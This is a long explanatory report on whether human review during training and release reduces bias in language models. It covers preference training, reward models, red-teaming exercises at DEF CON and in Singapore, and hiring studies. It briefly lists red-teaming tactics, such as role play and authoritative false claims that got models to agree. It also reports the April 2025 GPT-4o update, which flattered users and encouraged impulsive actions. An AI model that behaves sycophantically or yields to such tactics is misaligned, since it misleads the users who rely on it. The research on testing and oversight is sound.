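implicit reward ∝ ln(probability after DPO ÷ probability before DPO)

If DPO doubles the probability of a sentence that calls transgender people unfit for professional work, but leaves the probability of the same sentence about another group unchanged, the logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.69 and 0. The training has in effect rewarded the stigma against transgender people.

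*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences that differ only in the group named. An unbiased model would give the higher reward to the sentence about transgender, non-binary or other gender-diverse people in half of the pairs. In seven of the eight DPO models tested, the share was significantly higher, reaching 91.5 per cent in one version of Llama 13B. Some of the difference may reflect how natural the sentences sound, since stigmatising claims about majority groups are rare in ordinary text.

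The models' writing showed a similar pattern. Ovalle and colleagues gave them openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and used a classifier to judge the continuations. For the original Llama 13B, negative continuations were 3.9 percentage points more common for gender-diverse people than for men and women. After SFT and DPO, the gap was 13.1 points. But applying DPO directly to the base model reduced the gap in both Pythia models tested, so preference training does not always make this bias worse.

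Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers reviewed the documentation of 15 leading model families, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The developers' bias benchmarks all covered men and women, but few covered gender-diverse people. Only the documentation for Claude models described testing the preferences themselves for bias. Developers may have published more since then.

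### African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on standard comparisons and on versions that software had translated into African American English. On average, the models identified the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the dialect version it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the PIN.

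All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English than to text translated by software into African American English, even when the user had written in that dialect. On texts written by people, however, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. The translation software may partly explain the difference, because speakers who checked some of its rules had rated the results as only moderately natural. But the human-written texts were mostly social media posts without a question, which reward models rarely score in practice. Neither test establishes how a reward model would score a natural answer in the dialect.

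Later work makes a uniform penalty look less likely. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models had a significant average preference, but the direction depended on the task. Scores were slightly higher for mainstream English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. An audit that used only algorithm problems could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used only logic or planning problems.

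It is also unclear what the reward model should favour. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A sensible minimum is for the reward model to judge the content of an answer equally well in either dialect. Speakers of African American English should decide whether it should also reward replying to them in their dialect.

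### What an audit misses

An audit with counterfactual pairs can find bias only in how the reward model treats features that someone thought to test. For example, a team that tests only names associated with men and women and text in African American English will miss bias against non-binary people and speakers of Indian English. Ferrara and colleagues argue that the people affected should help decide which features count as bias. These people can also suggest features that the developer would not have considered.

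Scoring every word in a reward model's vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did, also helps because developers do not have to guess in advance which words will score highest. But scores for single words can be misleading. Elle found that words used only in a dialect scored higher in isolation than words used only in mainstream English, although full texts showed no such consistent preference. Developers should therefore also collect complete answers, read those with unusually high or low scores, and test any suspicious pattern with new counterfactual pairs.

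A test for the right feature can still use too few pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a strong preference but not a 55 per cent lean. As with raters' labels, detecting that lean reliably takes about 780 pairs. Reward models can score thousands of pairs for little money, so the main expense is paying people to check that the rewritten answers differ only in the intended feature.

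## Testing the trained model and deciding on release

Any bias that reviewers miss in the data, preference labels or reward model ends up in the trained model. Before the public can use the model, some people probe it for failures, others score samples of its answers, and someone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new ChatGPT models in early 2025. Software tested each model on fixed sets of questions, and experienced staff chatted with it to judge how it behaved. Separate safety tests covered malicious use and sensitive subjects such as suicide. If a model might pose severe new risks, people inside and outside the company also tried to break its safeguards. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings and how they used it.

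| Method | What people do | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Try to provoke failures with prompts of their own | That a failure exists and how to trigger it |
| Structured paired tests | Write matched prompts and check the labels | How often the model treats groups differently on prompts of that kind |
| Expert spot checks | Chat freely with the model | Whether something seems wrong that nobody thought to measure |
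| A/B tests | Use the model and rate its answers | Which model users like better |

### Red teaming for bias

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. Testers write prompts they think might cause a failure, read the answers and adjust their approach, so they can find problems that no fixed test covers.

The first large public red-teaming exercise took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days. Bias was one of four broad subjects, along with factual accuracy, misdirection and cybersecurity. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives a total of 17,469 conversations.

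Asking a model to play a role or write a story was among the most successful tactics. Testers could also get a model to agree with false claims by speaking with authority about the subject. The organisers warned that ordinary users may do this by accident, because people tend to mention their preferences and personal details in conversation. But the results were poorly suited to comparing developers, because the data did not include which company's model had written each answer. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with extra filters.

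CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, written by a winner, explains that the organisers of a follow-up challenge were looking for major flaws rather than one-off failures. Participants had to find problems missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model is supposed to do.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes an exercise in Singapore that focused on bias. In November 2024, IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They first agreed which stereotypes mattered most in each country. The Indian group put caste first, for example, and the South Korean group included physical appearance.

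The experts then tested four models in English and in a regional language, using the kind of prompts an ordinary user might write. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators agreed that 1,335 of them were. In December, another 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 answers, and the annotators agreed that 1,887 of those were biased.

One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, and to choose suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Someone unfamiliar with Singaporean names would probably have missed the stereotyping. Questions about flattering traits also exposed bias. When a tester asked whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was the prettiest, a model chose Seoul.

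### What the success rates mean

IMDA reports "success rates" of 49.2 per cent in English and 67.2 per cent in the regional languages. Testers flagged answers they considered biased, and the success rate is the share of those flagged answers that annotators accepted as biased, so it does not measure how often the models gave biased answers overall.

Two models can therefore have the same success rate even if one gives far more biased answers. Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. Testers flag 20 of the first model's answers and annotators accept 10, while testers flag 400 of the second model's and annotators accept 200. Both success rates are 50 per cent, although the second model gave 20 times as many biased answers.

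The difference between languages is also hard to interpret. IMDA thinks it may mean that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' language skills affected the result. The scoring may also have affected it, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers from the in-person event, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. If the national annotators were more willing to call an answer harmful, the scores would differ even if the models were equally biased in both languages.

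Testers needed only one prompt to produce 86.1 per cent of the accepted failures. Biased answers were clearly not hard to obtain, but testers had a reason to look for quick failures because they earned three points for a failure that took one prompt and only one point for a failure that took three.

The exercise is good evidence that everyday questions can trigger these failures. Repeating it would not show whether newer models are better, because the testers chose their own prompts and did not give every model the same ones. IMDA's second challenge, in 2026, tested for data leakage instead of bias.

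### Turning a failure into a measurement

To find out how common a failure is, a developer has to build a structured test for it, with fixed prompts in matched versions and many answers to each.

The story about the prisoners shows why. There are six ways to match three names with three crimes, so a model that matched them at random would produce the flagged combination in one story in six. A single story is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype. But if the combination appeared in 50 of 100 such stories, when chance would produce about 17, the model would almost certainly be biased.

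Several testers asked which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and the models picked one. IMDA suspects that the models may have chosen whichever group came first. Asking again with the groups in reverse order would show whether they did, and some apparent biases may disappear in such a test.

A structured test covers only the prompts someone thought to include. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes were very rare in random ChatGPT chats, yet the experts in Singapore found hundreds of biased answers in half a day. The two studies covered different models and biases, but both results could be true of a single model, since the experts were searching for weak spots. It makes sense to red-team first, then build structured tests around what the testers find. These tests should also include some ordinary user requests, so that the developer can estimate how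 many people a bias will affect.

### When nobody names the group

Both kinds of test can miss covert bias if every prompt names the group. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They showed language models tweets in African American English and in standard English, and measured which traits and jobs the models associated with the writer. The method was adapted from the matched-guise technique, in which linguists in the 1960s played people recordings of the same message in different accents and asked what they thought of the speaker. Human feedback training had reduced the models' negative stereotypes when a prompt named Black people, but not when only the dialect suggested the writer's race.

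A model could give a reassuring answer when a reviewer asks its opinion of Black people, yet still link their dialect with bad traits. However, Hofmann and colleagues tested finished models that differed in more than their use of human feedback, so the results don't isolate the effect of that feedback.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained their own models to isolate the effect. For each trait, they calculated

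association = average of ln(probability of the trait after the dialect tweet ÷ probability after the standard tweet)

If a model assigns "lazy" twice the probability after the dialect version, the association score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

Researchers trained the base model Llama 3 8B with DPO on Anthropic's public set of human preferences. On pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the model's associations between traits and the dialect rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Nearly all the traits moved by about the same amount, so those most strongly linked to the dialect before training remained so afterwards. When the prompts named a race, the associations changed by −0.365 on average with a standard deviation of 0.232, so the pattern changed more. Two other methods of preference training, ORPO and RLOO, also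 left the covert, dialect-based pattern largely intact. Fine-tuning the model before DPO made its associations even more resistant to change.

The contrast between covert and overt bias is less clear in the rest of the results. When the dialect and standard tweets differed in meaning, the changes varied between traits almost as much as in the test that named a race. Llama 3 also linked the dialect with both very negative and very positive traits, so its bias was not simply hostile. Overt bias had not gone away either, since the five traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model tested.

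Barnhart and colleagues suggest that preference data often contains too little contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues give the same explanation for opinions. If neither answer in a pair judges a speaker by dialect, the pair doesn't train the model to stop doing so.

### Comparing people side by side

The format of a developer's test can also hide dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Each pair expressed the same message in African American English and standard English. The models rated the tweets separately in one test and side by side in the other.

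The researchers measured the bias with Cohen's d, the average difference in rating divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard English tweet scores 0.4 points higher for intelligence on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, d is 0.5, conventionally a medium-sized effect. d was above 0.5 for 67 per cent of the traits when DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets separately, and for 91 per cent when it rated them side by side. Bias also increased for most traits in the other two models when they rated tweets side by side, though further tests on other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase.

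Employers may well ask a model to rank candidates, so a developer who tests only one application at a time before deciding on release could underestimate the bias that applicants will face.

In the side-by-side test, two of the three models became more biased when told which dialect each tweet was in. Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when the group was named. Kondapally and colleagues present the two results as contradictory, but their test named the dialect, not the group. A model may have learned to avoid negative statements about "Black people" without learning to do the same for "AAVE" (African American Vernacular English).

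Most of this research compares only two dialects, so it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to race or to the low prestige of non-standard English. A study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing more than half a million scores. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

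Dialect can also affect a model's accuracy. Elle tested models on reasoning problems in both dialects and found that accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower in African American English. Adding random typing errors to the standard version reduced accuracy by at most 1.23 points. A model could pass every stereotype test and still give some users worse answers, so dialect tests should include ordinary tasks.

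### Fixing one bias can worsen another

A developer who finds a bias shortly before release will probably look for a quick fix. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four such fixes on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One was an instruction in the prompt to avoid stereotypes. Two removed a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations as it ran, and the fourth edited some of its parameters. The researchers targeted one type of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then tested the model for all four.

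They used StereoSet, which also includes an unrelated sentence with each pair, so its overall score can combine bias with coherence:

score = C × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

C is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A perfect model has C = 100 and S = 50, which gives a score of 100.

Across 160 experiments that each tried to reduce one kind of bias, the score for that bias improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent. Scores for the other kinds of bias became significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of 480 comparisons. Attempts to reduce racial bias, for example, worsened the score for profession bias, lowering it by 3.2 points on average.

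A fix that reduces bias can still lower the score if it also reduces coherence. If C is 90 and S is 60, the score is 72. Reducing S to 55 and C to 75 lowers the score to 67.5. Some of the damage Chand and colleagues found was therefore a loss of coherence. The results for religion are also noisy because they rest on only 78 test items.

But stereotypes themselves also increased in many cases. The researchers think this happens because models do not store race, religion and gender as separate concepts. Text about religion often mentions ethnicity and the roles of men and women, so changing how a model represents one affects the others.

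Further training can have similar side effects. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the dialect gap for half the traits and often widened it for the others. In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The gap for laziness shrank when the model rated tweets separately, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the gaps that grew.

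After every fix, the developer has to repeat the tests for all groups, in every format users will encounter, and check that the answers are still good. Some of the prompts should be new, since a model can learn to pass the ones used to design the fix.

### The GPT-4o update

Finding a problem helps little if the finding does not affect the release. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

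OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI chose to rely on these results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

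The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this bias because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used those ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests. If people tend to reward flattery, the preference that makes a model sycophantic will also make it look better in the test. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model differently, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the metrics.

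OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the model was clearly not behaving as intended, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These commitments come from OpenAI's own account of the failure, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

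In this case, the testers provided human review but not human oversight, because the company could overrule them. A veto might not have been enough, since a tester who can say only that a model feels off may hesitate to stop a launch. Testers also need time to investigate an impression and turn it into a measurement. A company could let any tester pause a release until someone has run a structured test of the suspected problem.

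### What developers publish

Developers describe many of their tests in system cards, public documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI says it publishes them for big new launches, but a smaller update can also change a model's behaviour, as one to GPT-4o did. OpenAI admitted that the release notes for that update contained too little information.

A bias score in a system card is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how it used the score. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Readers therefore need to know what result would have stopped the release and who had the power to stop it. They also need to know who wrote the prompts, which groups and languages the prompts covered, and whether people checked the labels from any automatic grader.

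### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 applies to the provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

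Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these rules requires anyone to supervise preference training or gives a tester the power to block a release.

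A company that offers a general-purpose language model is not subject to Articles 10 and 14 unless it also provides a high-risk system. It has separate duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also conduct and document adversarial testing, including red teaming.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the dates that apply in the current consolidated text of the Act.

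## Evidence on whether human review reduces bias

Human review reduces bias only if the resulting model or decision is less biased than it would have been without the reviewer. To test this, a study has to vary the review, for example by comparing outcomes with and without it, and measure bias rather than accuracy or speed, but few studies do both.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is typical of studies that come close to testing whether human review reduces bias but don't test it directly. In the experiment, 66 law students checked court debt cases with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster. The researchers also changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy. But they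 ran that test on the assistant alone, so it is unclear whether the names would have affected the students' decisions.

Most of the relevant evidence concerns people who supervise finished systems, especially in hiring.

### Professionals advised by a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back.

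The researchers used the results to train simple prediction models rather than language models. The "generic" versions took gender and nationality into account, while the "fair" versions did not. The generic versions strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if their choices performed well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI, and a third had the generic AI. The researchers warned this last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

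The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, though they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They favoured women when they had no AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

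EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, since discrimination persisted despite the warning and the professionals' power to overrule the AI. But the experiment doesn't show whether oversight reduced discrimination, because the researchers varied the AI and not the human review, and the generic AI did not decide alone in any group. The professionals often ignored the generic AI, so they may well have weakened the effect of its bias toward men.

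### Recruiters who made a shortlist fairer

A study of real recruitment suggests the opposite. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a CV database. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, and also search the database by hand, before deciding whom to contact.

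Kaya and Bogers measured fairness with a parity ratio:

parity ratio = share of women's CVs selected ÷ share of men's CVs selected

If a recruiter contacts 8 of every 1,000 women and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| How the candidates were chosen | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human selection | 0.699 |
| By recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
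| By recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.854 |
| – those they contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| – those they then found by searching | 0.876 |

The combination of recruiter and AI produced the most equal result, but the recruiters chose when to open the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The ratio also compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database, not just those suited to the job. Men make up 81 per cent of the electricians, for example, so a batch of vacancies with many electricians' jobs will have a lower ratio whoever selects the candidates. The gap between 0.813 and 0.854 could therefore reflect the vacancies rather than how recruiters worked. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as 0.063 but the averages differ by only 0.041. The larger figure matches the gap between 0.813 and 0.876,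 so it probably belongs to the later searches.

A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing, because the mix of vacancies cannot explain the change. For vacancies where recruiters opened the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Human selection thus closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity.

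The recruiters did this without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender, which Jobindex had hidden. (The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it.) Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from decisions made when recruiters could still see these details. If so, hiding them may have helped the recruiters correct the AI, because they could no longer apply the same bias.

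### Showing people the system's bias

Another approach is to tell reviewers how the system is biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

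For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black candidates and decisions about white candidates. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. This is weaker evidence for the chart than it appears, because participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance.

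Someone with no racial bias who makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time might easily be right about three of four Black candidates and two of four white ones, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates of each race, a gap that large is less likely to arise by chance.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 27 |
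| With the AI | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| With the AI and the chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so the decline is about what we would expect if nobody was biased and the chart had no effect. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated the design beforehand and found no significant effect from the differing numbers of questions, but their result still needs repeating with the same number of decisions in each condition. The experiment also used a simulated AI whose recommendations were balanced to give no useful information about who would reoffend, so it is a poor guide to how people would oversee a real system.

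### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could come from who was more biased to begin with, the people or the AI. If a reviewer partly follows the AI and partly their own judgment, then roughly

bias of the final decision = w × bias of the AI + (1 − w) × bias of the reviewer

where w is the weight the reviewer gives to the AI. At Jobindex, recruiters working alone had a more equal ratio than the AI, so involving them should help. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals leaned towards women and the generic AI towards men, and the AI's influence was strong enough to reverse the direction.

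By the same reasoning, an algorithm should sometimes be able to correct people. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers an algorithm's risk score for each case reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports no sign that screeners in a similar setting added to racial disparities by following an algorithm's recommendations selectively.

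An organisation should therefore measure its reviewers' bias before relying on them as a safeguard, but managers do not always do so. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed randomly selected business decision-makers arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable. The arguments led them to abandon AI for human review, even where the AI reduced gender and racial disparities.

The formula cannot fully explain the figure of 0.854, because a mixture of 0.699 and 0.813 cannot exceed 0.813. Either the choice of vacancies raised the figure, or looking at the AI's list changed how recruiters searched afterwards.

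Working conditions may matter too. Besides competence and authority, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers practise on cases where the system is wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and face no professional penalty for overriding it. Jobindex's recruiters were responsible for the final list, could look for other candidates and later saw how candidates responded. The Commission's participants had to pick one of two strangers and received no feedback. In interviews, some said they represented their employer's perspective, and they expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines.

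Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A single online session may therefore be a poor guide to how reviewers behave after a year of use.

These explanations are plausible but untested. A platform like Jobindex could test them by randomly deciding which vacancies come with an AI list and whether recruiters can see candidates' gender.

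### Engineers who build the model

The studies so far concern people who use a model. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, experimented on the people who build one. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from biographical details. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

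- One received training data with a realistic flaw, in that some kinds of people were missing from it.
- One received data without this flaw.
- One received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- One received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

The programs had to predict scores for 20,000 people. The researchers knew the real scores, so they could measure the errors for each group. They also changed a person's recorded gender and checked whether the predicted score changed.

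Biased data caused most of the bias. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to bonuses when the data was good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

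Women, minority engineers and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs than other engineers. However, two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging predictions across genders improved the predictions. A mixed team may therefore help because its members make different mistakes, even if no member is less biased than the others.

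The experiment is strong evidence that telling builders to watch for bias is not enough. But the engineers built small prediction programs, and nobody reviewed their work, so it does not show what a reviewer would have caught. The published summary also gives few effect sizes, which makes it hard to judge how much a developer would gain from better data.

### Feeding reviewers' verdicts back into a model

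Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to human review of training data in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. They showed 58 people without AI expertise a model's decisions to approve or reject loans, and asked them to mark decisions as fair or unfair. The researchers reversed the decisions marked unfair, added them to the training data and retrained the model.

Parity here is the approval rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured. It improved slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.46 to 0.47 for age and from 0.65 to between 0.66 and 0.68 for marital status. Accuracy fell by up to 1.6 percentage points. When the researchers instead retrained a separate model on each reviewer's verdicts, gender parity worsened in about a quarter of the models.

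Changes of 0.01 are small enough that they might disappear if the training were repeated. A control model retrained with the same number of randomly reversed decisions would help show whether the reviewers' judgment caused the improvement.

The reviewers' ideas of fairness also seem to have differed from the researchers' measures. Of the 49 who adjusted how much each factor should count, 39 changed the weight of car ownership and only 28 changed the weight of gender. Taka and colleagues suggest that some were considering whether applicants could afford the loan. A developer who asks people to mark unfair decisions without defining unfairness may therefore get useful opinions about lending but little reduction in gender bias.

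### Why results from finished systems transfer poorly to training

Raters' biases can cancel out because each rater's label is combined with thousands of others, whereas a recruiter's decision affects one vacancy. Suppose that half of raters choose a biased answer 60 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 40 per cent of the time. Their combined labels are evenly split, so by the formula for preference training given earlier, the model's bias does not change. If the same people were recruiters, each applicant would still face the bias of one recruiter.

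If every rater chose the biased answer 55 per cent of the time, the same people working as recruiters would make biased decisions 55 per cent of the time, but their ratings could push the model to give biased answers 88 per cent of the time, as in the earlier worked example. A hiring experiment can therefore overstate the harm from individual prejudices and greatly understate the harm from shared ones.

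Raters who label text during training do not see the people whom a biased model affects. They see two pieces of text and rarely learn how their labels affected the model. A recruiter can notice that a shortlist includes no women, and may hear from a rejected candidate. A recruiter who overrules a recommendation also changes the outcome immediately, whereas a rater's correct label may have little effect if a later training stage reverses it.

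Judging a model's answers is also hard in itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After checking, they were more confident in its answers, even when those were wrong. The study measured accuracy, not social bias, but it gives reason to doubt that more time and a search engine will make raters reliable.

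### The search for a direct test

Four searches of arXiv found no study that varied human review and then measured the resulting language model's bias. The searches covered experiments that varied human review at a training stage, studies of people reviewing fine-tuning data, comparisons of rater groups, and work on feedback from lay people. Such a study may exist elsewhere, for example inside a company, and several published studies come close.

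In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. They used DPO to train seven language models on different groups' ratings. According to an automatic grader, models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings did.

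How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Compared with untrained models, toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, by 16 when they used the majority rating, and by only 4 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well (23 points). The result supports the earlier warning about discarding disagreements.

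Toxicity differs from bias, however, since a polite model can still prefer male candidates. Participants also rated how stereotyped each answer was, and men saw about a fifth less stereotyping than women. Ali and colleagues did not use these ratings for training. Repeating their experiment with the stereotype ratings, and testing the models with paired prompts, would be a fairly easy way to start filling the gap.

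InstructGPT allows a rough comparison between a model with human feedback and one without. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model with feedback showed no significant improvement on CrowS-Pairs or on Winogender, a test of gender bias. But InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first, so the result is weak evidence about what raters looking for bias could achieve.

*From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) describes an experiment that varied the training data but not the review. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on text with gendered words replaced by neutral ones. On a measure of bias between men and women, this reduced bias in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but increased it in Phi-1.5. A reviewer could therefore approve sensible edits that reduce bias in some models and increase it in another.

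Recruiting more reviewers from a neglected group may not help. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models' content moderation judgments with those of different groups of people. The models' judgments stayed far from one group's no matter how many of its members had contributed to the dataset. Models from different organisations deviated in nearly the same way, which suggests that pretraining is the cause. If so, changing the raters without changing the pretraining text may have little effect.

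### The evidence stage by stage

Earlier sections describe some of the best evidence, such as the study in which members of the public wrote a model's constitution.

| Stage | Kind of review | Best evidence | What the researchers varied | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Checking sources, filters and samples | Yahia and colleagues' 25 data recipes | The text | Whether people's review of a recipe leads to a less biased model |
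| SFT | Writing, editing or correcting examples | *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*; Beck and colleagues on correcting AI labels | The wording of the text; how people checked labels | Whether checking examples changes the model's bias |
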